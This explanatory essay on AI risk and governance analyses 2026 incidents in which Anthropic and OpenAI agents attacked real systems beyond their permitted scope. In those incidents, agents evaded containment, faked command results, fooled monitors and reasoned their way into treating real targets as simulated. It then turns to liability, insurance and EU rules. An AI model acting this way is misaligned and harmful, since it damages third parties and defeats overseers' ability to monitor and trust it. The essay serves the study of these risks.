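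Moderate disagreement about each of these four steps leads to much larger disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who gives each step a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, would put the whole argument at about 66% (0.9⁴), while someone who gives each step 50% would put it at about 6%. Even if all four steps hold, the system would still have to be capable enough to do irreversible damage.

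### Testing what the models would have done

Anthropic tried to find out why its models had attacked real companies. Its researchers restarted a model from partway through its transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, signs that the target is real should stop it.

| Model | What it wrote about the target | What happened in the reruns |
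|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | It kept attacking as the signs of reality grew clearer, and stopped only when they were unambiguous |
| Internal research model | A replica of the whole internet, then real | It stopped in the original run, but carried on in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | It attacked much less often after clues that nobody had authorised the attack |

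The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could interpret the evidence correctly, but during the task it tended to interpret it in whichever way let it continue. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to risk harm for the sake of a task.

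In a second experiment, Anthropic built an imitation of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did this only after their output stated that the environment was simulated, which it was. The experiment can't show whether the 30% overstates how often they would do this to a real company or whether the claim of a simulation was again a convenient excuse. Anthropic designed the test and sells the models, which is a good reason to want the independent investigation it has agreed with METR.

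OpenAI's follow-up test suggests that whether a model attacks the infrastructure around it depends more on the instructions and software it runs with than on the model itself. On the same security tasks, the rate of such attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

Instructions can also encourage bad behavior. Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reports tests in which researchers told Claude Opus 4.6 to "single-mindedly optimize a narrow objective". The model appeared more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive the other participants. That instruction is close to a request for ruthlessness, but many businesses would give an agent a similar one.

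### Misalignment, error or poor instructions

Both companies changed their diagnosis. In July Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they had no internet access and seemed to believe it. After the reruns, it concluded that the models were misaligned and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes a similar change. The company at first saw mainly a security problem, and later saw models that resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

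Poor instructions contributed. Anthropic had set no limits on where its models could look for the hidden text, and thought that clear limits would probably have kept them off the internet. *谷歌首席科学家警告* (刘, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes a stranger case that Anthropic disclosed in October. Claude was carrying out tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and its instructions restricted some actions but did not forbid submitting forms. It sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose spam filter caught it. No employer would think to forbid this, and a sensible employee wouldn't need the rule. A system is not well aligned if it behaves well only when its instructions cover every case.

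Shah and colleagues' definition of misalignment depends on what the system knows, and the OpenAI agents fit it most clearly. They got around barriers meant to contain them, and some continued the attack after writing that it was probably unauthorised. Opus 4.7's behaviour is closer to an honest mistake, because it became much more cautious when the evidence showed that it lacked permission. Mythos 5 falls between the two, but closer to misalignment. Human error contributed to all these cases, but that doesn't rule out misalignment, because a system can knowingly exploit a human mistake.

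### The case against alarm

Sceptics can accept nearly all of these facts and still reject the conclusion. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) argues that OpenAI's managers failed to use ordinary safeguards and that nothing shows the agents were uncontrollable. An internal team saw forbidden internet access on 26 May but did not stop it. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports. After another alarm in early July revealed that agents had taken over the internal server, OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests. It found the last active copy on 29 July, 64 days after the first warning. On this view, calling the agents "rogue" gives the company a legal defence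 by making a management failure look like an unforeseeable escape.

The agents were also clumsy. They disrupted one another's work, ignored requests to pause and spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Escaping control permanently would require carrying out long plans with few mistakes while hiding from people who were searching for the system. A system can be very good at single tasks and still be too unreliable for that. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its errors, it will complete 100 steps about 37% of the time, but 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time.

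Sceptics can add that Anthropic's newer models behave better than Mythos 5, and that the most frightening behaviour has come from staged tests or from models running without their usual protections. All of this makes the incidents poor evidence that people are about to lose control.

The gap between capability and reliability could close quickly. If the agent in the example made a tenth as many errors, it would complete 1,000 steps 37% of the time. It would do even better if it could notice and fix its mistakes, as capable agents often can.

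METR had examined this danger before the break-ins. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. METR also thought they lacked the judgement and reliability to survive a serious investigation, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. The events of July seem to support both findings. OpenAI's agents kept a message board going for weeks before the people in charge understood what it was, and OpenAI shut the agents down once it investigated properly.

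The danger remains even if the managers were to blame. If a leading laboratory dismissed repeated alarms about agents it could still switch off, it might do the same with agents it could not switch off. The July agents also made little effort to hide from people. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results, but the ones the investigators saw were easy to spot, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. More capable agents that did try to deceive humans would be a much harder problem.

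The break-ins are strong evidence that systems cheat on imperfect objectives and gather useful access along the way. They provide much less evidence about whether a system would form lasting goals of its own, or defeat people trying to stop it. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, went further than the evidence by calling the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one we get.

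### How soon

In 2023 Hassabis described the danger from AGI as a "decade away plus", and by July 2026 he thought AGI was probably only a few years off. Three years of that decade had already passed, but his estimate still moved earlier, perhaps by several years. In 2025, Shah and colleagues considered it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030.

Research has also sped up, at least at one company. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a clear way to score success, and judgement on messier work may not be improving as fast. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence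 that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate.

The size of each jump in ability may matter more for safety than when very capable AI arrives. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities grow fairly smoothly, though perhaps very fast, as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, weaker systems will show most problems first, as they did in 2026, and developers can test remedies on those systems. A sudden jump could produce a dangerous system before anyone had seen a milder version of its faults. Even smooth growth could leave only months to fix such faults.

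### What developers can do

To improve oversight in training, OpenAI is building graders that look at how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping or asking when a task is broken. For work that people can't judge unaided, Shah and colleagues propose amplified oversight, which uses AI to help the human judge. For example, one system might write a program while another searches it for hidden flaws and explains them to a person who could not have found them alone. This works only if the second system is honest and hard to fool, and Mythos 5 fooled some monitors.

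Shah and colleagues warn that punishing a model whenever a monitor catches it behaving badly may teach it to hide the behaviour and keep doing it. That would also make the chain of thought, which both companies depended on in their investigations, unreliable as evidence.

Developers also need to know which part of the training went wrong. OpenAI found that complicated cheating became more common during one training run behind its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. Anthropic found no single cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, though adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the problem on a new test. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and ask whether a company's planned fix would address the cause. METR says a full investigation could take weeks or months.

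Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings so that people don't have to trust its account of itself. Anthropic's analysis found weak evidence that Mythos 5 sometimes sounded more certain that its surroundings were fake than its internal state justified. A reliable version of this analysis would be very valuable because it could distinguish an honest mistake from a convenient one. For now, interpretability can add to other evidence but can't replace it.

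Testing for dangerous tendencies has improved since the summer, and both companies now test for the behaviour that surprised them, but rare behaviour remains hard to find. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of missing it, while a million tasks in real use would produce about 100 cases. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also hide faults that occur much more often.

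A safety case is a written argument that a system is safe, with evidence for each claim. Its main benefit is that the company has to state its assumptions. A safety case for Anthropic's exercises would have depended on the claim that the test machines had no internet connection, and somebody could have checked that beforehand. For a system much more capable than its makers, the hardest claim to support would be that it has no harmful goals, and no current method can establish that with confidence.

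Any of these methods may fail, so developers also restrict and monitor systems in use to limit the harm a misaligned one could do.

Slower development gives all this work more time. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In late August it was still holding back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. A pause is most useful if the company has decided beforehand what evidence would justify ending it. Pausing is also expensive, and a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful rivals. This is one reason Anthropic wants developers to coordinate their pace.

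## Why the three categories call for different responses

A company that finds bias in its hiring tool can correct the tool and test it again. A company whose system has permanently escaped its control gets no second attempt. Four features of a risk largely decide which response can work:

- Adversary: whether anyone, or any AI system, is working against the defence.
- Feedback: whether people can see mistakes and correct them.
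- Stakes: how large the harm is, and whether anyone can reverse it.
- Payment: whether a court could make somebody pay for the harm.

| | Near-term harms | Misuse | AGI risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | None | A person, unless the misuse is careless | Possibly the AI system |
| Feedback | Good, if somebody measures | Patchy, because attackers hide and adapt | Good for mild early cases, perhaps none for the worst |
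| Stakes | Small per case, large in total, often partly reversible | From one stolen pension to an epidemic | Possibly worldwide and permanent |
| Payment | Often possible, if victims can prove the harm | Attackers are hard to catch and developers are rarely liable | The worst harm exceeds any company's assets |
| What tends to work | Audits, corrections and lawsuits | Limits on access, monitoring, better-defended targets | Tests before release, containment |

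The table describes typical cases. Some risks have the features of a different column, and those features are then a better guide to the response than the category label. A lawyer who files invented citations is misusing AI, but nobody is attacking anything, the other side usually spots the mistake and the court knows whom to punish. That case needs much the same treatment as a near-term harm. An epidemic that somebody designed with AI is also misuse, but it could be as irreversible as a loss of control.

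### Defending against people and against systems

Shah and colleagues argue that defences against malicious people differ from defences against a misaligned AI system. To stop malicious people, a developer mainly tries to restrict access to dangerous abilities by guarding the model's weights, vetting users and training the model to refuse. These measures can't stop a misaligned system, which already has those abilities. The developer has to try to give the system acceptable goals and, in case that fails, treat it as an untrusted insider, much as a bank limits what any one employee can do with the vault.

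Developers can learn a lot from ordinary testing when there is no adversary, because nobody is searching for the failures it missed. If a chatbot gets 1% of voting deadlines wrong in a good test, it will probably get about 1% wrong in similar use. A filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests is much less reassuring, because an attacker can keep rewording a request. An attacker who tried 300 different wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of getting through, would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

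The defences against misuse and misalignment overlap. A monitor that watches an agent's network connections may catch a break-in whether a criminal ordered it or the agent started it. So the argument supports different priorities for the two risks, but it doesn't require entirely separate teams or tools.

Shah and colleagues' second argument is that developers cannot wait to see severe harms happen before deciding how to prevent them. Researchers could count chatbots' election errors after voters had received them, and companies could then fix some of the errors, but waiting for an engineered epidemic before acting would be unacceptable. Developers therefore face what the paper calls an "evidence dilemma", because they have to prepare before they have clear evidence that systems will have the dangerous abilities. If they prepare early, they may spend a great deal on a danger that never arrives,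 but if they wait for proof, they may be too late.

Shah and colleagues respond to this dilemma by prioritizing dangers whose causes they can already foresee and leaving more speculative ones to later research. That is sensible but doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody still has to judge what is foreseeable. Severity alone can't justify a precaution, because almost any restriction would look worthwhile if we considered only the worst possible outcome and ignored its probability and the drawbacks of preventing it.

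### When to rely on lawsuits and when on rules

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. Regulation tells companies beforehand what they must do, and its strictest form is advance approval, under which a system must pass tests before anyone may release or use it. The economist Steven Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions that decide which works better:

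- Knowledge: liability leaves safety decisions to companies, which is an advantage if they understand the risk better than a regulator does.
- Ability to pay: a company has little reason to worry about damages beyond what it owns.
- Chance of escaping a lawsuit: a company that expects nobody to sue has little reason to worry about damages at all.
- Administrative cost: regulators have to supervise everyone, while courts need to act only after harm occurs.

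The last advantage is smaller than it looks because lawsuits are expensive. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the legal system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

For AI, the first condition favours liability in all three categories, since developers know their systems best. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil, a law professor, calls this the key advantage of liability. The government doesn't need to know how to make a system safe, because the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to find out. The second and third conditions weigh against liability for much of misuse and for the worst AGI risks.

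### A model with three cases

In Shavell (1983), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a company chooses the level of care that minimises the cost of its precautions plus the damages it expects to pay. For a single precaution, this reduces to two tests. Society benefits from the precaution if

Δp × H > c

but a company that considers only money will take it if

Δp × q × min(H, A) > c

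- Δp is how much the precaution lowers the probability of the harm.
- H is the size of the harm in dollars.
- c is the cost of the precaution.
- q is the chance that a court holds the company liable if the harm happens.
- A is the company's assets, so min(H, A) is the harm or the assets, whichever is smaller.

If the company is certain to be held liable and can pay for all the harm, the two tests are identical. Otherwise, the company may skip precautions society would want. The following three cases use invented numbers, and the first two assume the company could pay in full.

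| | Biased hiring tool | Cyberattack using a model | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in probability (Δp) | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| Harm (H) | $50 million | $5 billion | $10 trillion |
| Chance of being held liable (q) | 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Assets (A) | More than the harm | More than the harm | $100 billion |
| Cost of the precaution (c) | $2 million | $10 million | $1 billion |
| Benefit to society | $7.5 million | $50 million | $5 billion |
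| Expected saving to the company | $3.75 million | $1 million | $50 million |
| Does the company take the precaution? | Yes | No | No |

All three precautions benefit society by roughly four or five times what they cost, but only the first is worth it for the company.

Liability is enough to make the company take the precaution against bias, even though half of the harm would go unpunished. But if the chance of being held liable fell below about 27%, the precaution would save the company less than the $2 million it costs. That could easily happen, because rejected applicants can seldom prove discrimination. Liability for bias therefore depends on somebody auditing the tools and publishing the results. The company also has to estimate its own risk correctly. If it thought the precaution would lower the probability of harm by only 0.05, it would expect to save $1.25 million and wouldn't take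 it.

False information is harder to address through the courts. A client can sue a lawyer over a ruined case, but Weil points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that nobody would be entitled to sue over the general spread of misinformation. For that part of the near-term category, q is zero, and society has to depend on published error rates, competition between chatbots or direct rules.

**Misuse.** The company in the second case could afford to pay but rarely has to. Weil explains that under the American law that clearly applies to developers, a victim must prove negligence, usually by showing that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the injury. If a company ran all the standard tests and somebody then bypassed the safeguards to run an enormous scam, a court would probably not hold the company liable, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards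 were weak. Weil compares this to a car crash, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would be unlikely to ask whether the company should have released the model at all.

One remedy is strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. American courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger, and Weil wants them to treat frontier AI the same way. In the invented case, strict liability would be enough if it raised the chance of being held liable above 20%. It would do little about attacks that nobody can trace to a particular model.

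Another remedy is to increase the damages. If only one harm in 50 leads to payment, Shavell's rule is to multiply the damages by 50, so that the company pays for the full harm on average. Here the damages would be $250 billion, which would bankrupt most companies. Damages of a little over $50 billion would be enough to make this precaution worthwhile, but only for a company that had $50 billion to lose. Correcting for a low chance of being caught can therefore create the problem of the third case.

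**AGI.** In the third case a court is certain to hold the company liable, but the company can pay only 1% of the harm. The precaution would be worth $1 billion to the company only if it had at least $2 trillion to lose. Assuming certain liability is also optimistic, since a catastrophe of that size might leave no working courts.

The model includes only legal payments, but companies also care about their reputations, and their managers presumably want to avoid a global catastrophe. Concern for reputation restrains a company most when the people it harms are its customers. A rejected applicant isn't a customer of the company that sells the hiring tool, and most people harmed by a cyberattack or a loss of control would have no business relationship with the developer.

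Regulation does not always succeed where liability fails. In Shavell's formal model, the regulator cannot see how much risk each company creates, so it sets the same standard for all of them. Companies with below-average risks then spend too much on safety, and those with above-average risks spend too little. Adding liability usually helps, because it pushes the riskier companies to exceed the standard and lets the regulator set a lower one. But if companies are rarely sued or can pay for only a small part of the harm, liability adds nothing and the standard alone must limit the risk. The AGI case comes close to this, and it is also the case in which regulators know least about what to require. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that no set of rules could guarantee the safety of arbitrarily capable systems, short of a worldwide ban on building them.

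### What if nobody knows the probabilities?

Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, but nobody has such records for a loss of control over AI. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that without such records, estimates of catastrophic AI risk are personal judgements, which often differ by orders of magnitude, and that governments should not base policy on them.

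This makes it very hard to say whether the third precaution is worth taking. It benefits society only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. The invented figure is five times that, but a real estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The conclusion about liability is much less sensitive to the probability estimate. The company would have a financial reason to take the precaution only if it lowered the probability by more than 1 in 100. If the reduction is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the precaution is worth taking but the company has no financial reason to take it. People can therefore disagree about the danger by a factor of a hundred and still agree that lawsuits alone would not be enough to make the company act.

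### What insurance can add

An insurer that could see a company's precautions would charge a careful company less, which would reward safety before any harm happened. If the insurer can't see them, insurance may make the company less careful, a problem economists call moral hazard, because the company no longer bears the full cost of its carelessness.

Insurance suits ordinary harms best. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reports that brokers expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far, such as those from invented facts or copyright violations, although insurers have begun to exclude AI from some policies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) lists criteria for an insurable risk, including that losses happen by chance and are limited in size. A malicious attack fits the first criterion poorly, and a loss of control over AI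 clearly does not meet the second.

According to Trout, a company can insure at most about $20 billion commercially. Weil's figure is about $10 billion, which would cover roughly 1,000 deaths at the $10 million that American regulators assign to a life. American property and casualty insurers have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital altogether. Even if they put all of it behind the company in the third case, the precaution would lower a fair premium by only $550 million, which is less than its $1 billion cost.

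Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, nevertheless thinks insurers could reduce catastrophic risks below that limit. Young companies tend to be overconfident, and each gains only part of the benefit of its own safety research. A single specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, could inspect all of them and pay for research they would all use. Trout doesn't expect this to happen unless governments require the insurance. In an earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout accepts that even compulsory insurance could not fully replace regulation.

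Governments could cover the losses that insurers can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends copying the American scheme for nuclear accidents, in which insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry collectively pays about the next $13 billion and the government covers the rest. Weil objects that such a scheme is good at compensating victims but bad at preventing catastrophes, because it spares companies the cost of the largest ones. The objection follows from the model, since a cap on liability has the same effect as a low A.

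Trout's partial answer is that the government should charge companies for this cover according to the risk they create. If the charge were accurate, the precaution in the third case would cut the company's bill by $5 billion. But somebody would have to calculate the charge, and *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) concedes that a government agency would struggle to learn as much about the risk as the companies know.

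### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which are paid on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could easily have been far worse. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe even if it didn't happen.

If an AI system running a trial of a risky drug tricked 100 people into taking part, and each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary compensation would be $10 million. If the jury also found that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, the expected cost of that risk would be $2 billion, so each victim would receive another $20 million. The company would then have a reason to prevent the catastrophe, even though it could never have paid for one.

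Weil expects legal difficulties. American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the victim's loss. In this example, the award would be 200 times larger. Legislators could change the requirement of malice or recklessness, but constitutional limits on the size of awards would be harder to change.

The jury would also need to estimate the 0.2%. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury would have better evidence than a regulator because it would have seen how the system failed. That is a fair reply to people who prefer regulation, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who distrust the estimates themselves. Weil adds that juries don't need to be exact, because companies will still expect to pay roughly the right amount if the juries' errors are as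 likely to be too high as too low.

The proposal depends most on how often near misses happen. Suppose there were 1,000 near misses for every $10 trillion catastrophe, and the precaution in the third case reduced both by the same proportion. Courts could charge $10 billion for each near miss, which a company with $100 billion could pay, so the company would have a strong financial reason to take the precaution. If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, courts would have to charge $1 trillion for each. The company could pay at most $100 billion of that, so the precaution would save it about $500 million, less than the $1 billion it costs, and the company still wouldn't take it.

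The break-ins of July 2026 show that near misses happen, but nobody knows how many to expect for each catastrophe. The most dangerous kind of system might produce none. Weil acknowledges that a system that understands enough about its situation could behave well until it had a chance to break free, and accepts that advance approval may be necessary if near misses prove rare.

### The cost of blocking useful systems

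Advance approval works even if a company is poor and nobody would ever sue it, but any test will sometimes block a safe system. Suppose 100 systems apply for approval, one is dangerous, and each of the others would bring the public $2 billion in benefits. If the test catches a dangerous system 90% of the time and wrongly blocks 10% of the safe ones, it would block about ten safe systems, and the public would lose about $20 billion in benefits.

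If the dangerous system were certain to cause a $5 billion cyberattack, the test would prevent an expected $4.5 billion of harm and wouldn't be worth its cost. If the system had a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, the test would prevent an expected $90 billion of harm and would easily be worth its cost. Companies could reduce the cost by fixing blocked systems and reapplying, though even a delay can be expensive.

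Regulators also have to define which systems need approval, and broad categories can include the wrong ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a rule might label all AI in hiring as high-risk, although some of it makes important decisions and some merely turns scanned pages into text. Advance approval therefore makes most sense for a small number of systems that could do enormous damage. For a hiring tool, it is usually better to allow the sale, audit the results and hold the seller liable for discrimination.

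### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rely much less on restrictions of any kind. They favour resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage, whatever the cause. In the model, resilience reduces H. A hospital that keeps good backups loses less in a cyberattack, whichever AI model the attackers used and whether or not anyone can sue its developer.

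Their argument about misuse starts from the problem that harmful requests can look harmless, which is how the fraud on the dating apps stayed hidden. A developer that blocked every request for a persuasive email would mostly inconvenience honest people. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training target the fraud itself, and work equally well against fraudsters who write their own emails. In biology, the equivalent is to control dangerous materials and screen orders for them.

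They also argue that restricting access to AI, which they call nonproliferation, would make society more fragile. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so governments would need ever harsher controls to keep the technology scarce. More of the economy would depend on a few models, so one flaw could affect everyone who used them. The restrictions would also deprive defenders of useful tools.

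In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that restrictions could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by a few months at most. They argue that a measure needs stronger justification when it acts on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who didn't cause them or bypasses normal lawmaking. An approval law that a legislature debated and passed would avoid the third objection but not the first two. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later removed most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

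Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment of AGI a speculative risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that further research could show this. They expect organisations to trust systems with important decisions only after the systems have done well at less important ones. For example, if a robot stole paperclips because its owner wanted them quickly, people would switch it off and redesign it long before putting it in charge of a factory.

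The AI Futures Project, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes AI becoming superhuman within a few years, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group agrees that ordinary defences are useful while AI systems are about as capable as people. They expect these defences to fail against a far more capable adversary, much as a good password stops a common thief but not a determined intelligence agency. The best protection against such an adversary is to make sure it has no wish to attack, which means solving alignment. If the defensive AI systems are misaligned too, adding more of them won't help.

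They also reject the idea of a separate class of speculative risks. Skilled forecasters' estimates of the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war have differed tenfold, yet Narayanan and Kapoor treat nuclear war as a non-speculative danger. In early March 2020, some people doubted that COVID-19 would become a global disaster because the forecasts depended on unproven assumptions. The reply accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of a similar mistake, letting uncertainty about a danger lead them to act as if they were certain of safety. That is somewhat unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor recommend preparing through early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and research on risks. The main disagreement is whether the danger justifies measures that would have serious downsides if it turned out not to exist.

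The events of 2026 count against the confident version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misalignment. When its agents misbehaved, OpenAI restarted the tests instead of immediately redesigning the agents. But ordinary security would probably have prevented most of the damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted.

Their case is much stronger for misuse, because defences against it don't have to outwit a superhuman opponent. But resilience takes money and coordination, and they admit in their 2026 essay that governments have been bad at providing either. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. An attacker can use a new model on the day it comes out, while a hospital may need months to replace old software. Delaying the release of a dangerous model by a few months can therefore be worthwhile, if hospitals get the money and staff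 to replace that software in the meantime.

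## How governments and companies divide the work

Most laws and agencies deal mainly with one or two of the three categories, though no government has built its AI policy around them. Governments address near-term harms largely through discrimination and consumer law, usually after the harm has occurred. Security agencies and AI developers handle misuse and AGI risks, mostly before a model is released.

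| Instrument | Category | Whom it acts on | Before or after harm | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for high-risk uses | Near-term harms | Sellers and users of the system | Before | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU ban on "nudification" | Misuse | Sellers and users | Before, backed by fines | Applies since 2 December 2026 |
| EU duties for the most capable models | Misuse and AGI risks | Developers | Before and after release | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
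| UK AI Security Institute | Misuse and AGI risks | Developers that cooperate | Before | Tests models but has no rules to enforce |
| US executive order | Misuse, chiefly cyberattacks | Developers that volunteer | Before | Signed on 2 June 2026 |
| US state lawsuits over chatbots | Mainly near-term harms | OpenAI | After | Filed in June and October 2026 |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Misuse and AGI risks | The company itself | Before | Partly voluntary |
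| Hassabis's standards body | Misuse and AGI risks | Developers of frontier models | Before | A proposal |

### Europe's postponed rules on bias and accuracy

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates many systems according to their use, and hiring is one of the uses it treats as high-risk. A company that sells a high-risk hiring system must address bias, poor accuracy and unpredictable behaviour before selling it, and the employer that uses it also has duties. On paper, this is the most ambitious attempt to prevent near-term harms rather than compensate people for them.

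Most of it does not apply yet. The duties for listed uses such as hiring were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of an already regulated product, such as a medical device, the duties start on 2 August 2028. The amendment's stated reason is that both the technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late. That is a fair reason for some delay, since companies can't easily comply with standards that haven't been written.

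The delay may last much longer for some tools. A system already on the market when the duties start will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A hiring tool that went on sale in November 2027 and kept the same design could therefore remain exempt indefinitely, and its seller could go on supplying new customers. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. AI products change often, so many will lose the exemption, but it gives sellers a reason to launch before the deadline and to put off a redesign that might have reduced bias.

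The amendment also makes bias easier to find. To check whether a tool treats ethnic groups differently, an employer may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU data protection law normally restricts. Employers and developers may now use such data when it is strictly necessary for detecting and correcting serious bias and no other data, including invented data, would work. They must delete it afterwards. An employer that could find the bias with fictitious applications, as Gao and colleagues did, would have to use those. The amendment allows most of these companies to look for bias but does not require them to.

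Until December 2027, a rejected applicant has to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law and will usually find it hard to prove what the software did.

### The ban on nudification

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a realistic fake nude. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that the EU's ban took effect on 2 December. The ban covers sexual images of identifiable people made without their explicit consent and AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

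The ban covers apps built to make these images. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images without significant technical changes and the company lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the images. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

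This is an unusually direct way to make developers responsible for misuse. Under the American negligence law that Weil describes, a victim has to sue and show that the developer skipped an established precaution. Under this ban, an authority can fine a developer for poor safeguards without waiting for a victim to come forward. The ban works partly because the forbidden result is easy to recognise. A similar ban on models that help fraudsters would be much harder to write, because a fraudulent email can look exactly like an honest one.

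A ban also depends on enforcement. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported the day after the ban began that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short a test, but national authorities, not the Commission, will deal with most independent apps, and they may not be ready. According to a European Parliament briefing cited by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission by March 2026 which office would be their point of contact, though the deadline was August 2025.

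Other new EU rules address deception more generally. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that since 2 August chatbots have had to tell users that they are not human, and that deepfakes must carry a label. AI-generated material also needs a mark that software can detect, though generators already on the market had until 2 December to add one. These duties will mainly protect people from being fooled by accident. Someone making a deepfake to swing an election will not label it and may well choose a generator that leaves no mark.

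### Europe's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act places separate duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause very large-scale harm. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The experts who drafted the accompanying code of practice assumed that the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, most of them no longer at the frontier.

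The code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is voluntary, but following it is one way to comply with the Act. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must always assess four risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents.
- Loss of control.
- Large-scale cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

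Three of these are mainly misuse, and loss of control is an AGI risk. Near-term harms are not listed as a separate risk. Elsewhere, the code lists bias and invented facts, along with power-seeking and collusion with other AI systems, as tendencies that might contribute to a larger risk. Developers must also look for further risks, and the code gives discrimination and privacy as examples. Each developer can therefore decide whether bias in its model is serious enough to assess.

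For each risk, the developer defines levels of danger, describes the safeguards it would need at each level, and estimates when its models will reach the next level. It must carry out a full assessment before putting a model on the market and report the results to the Commission's AI Office. But the developer itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it doesn't have to wait for an official to approve the model.

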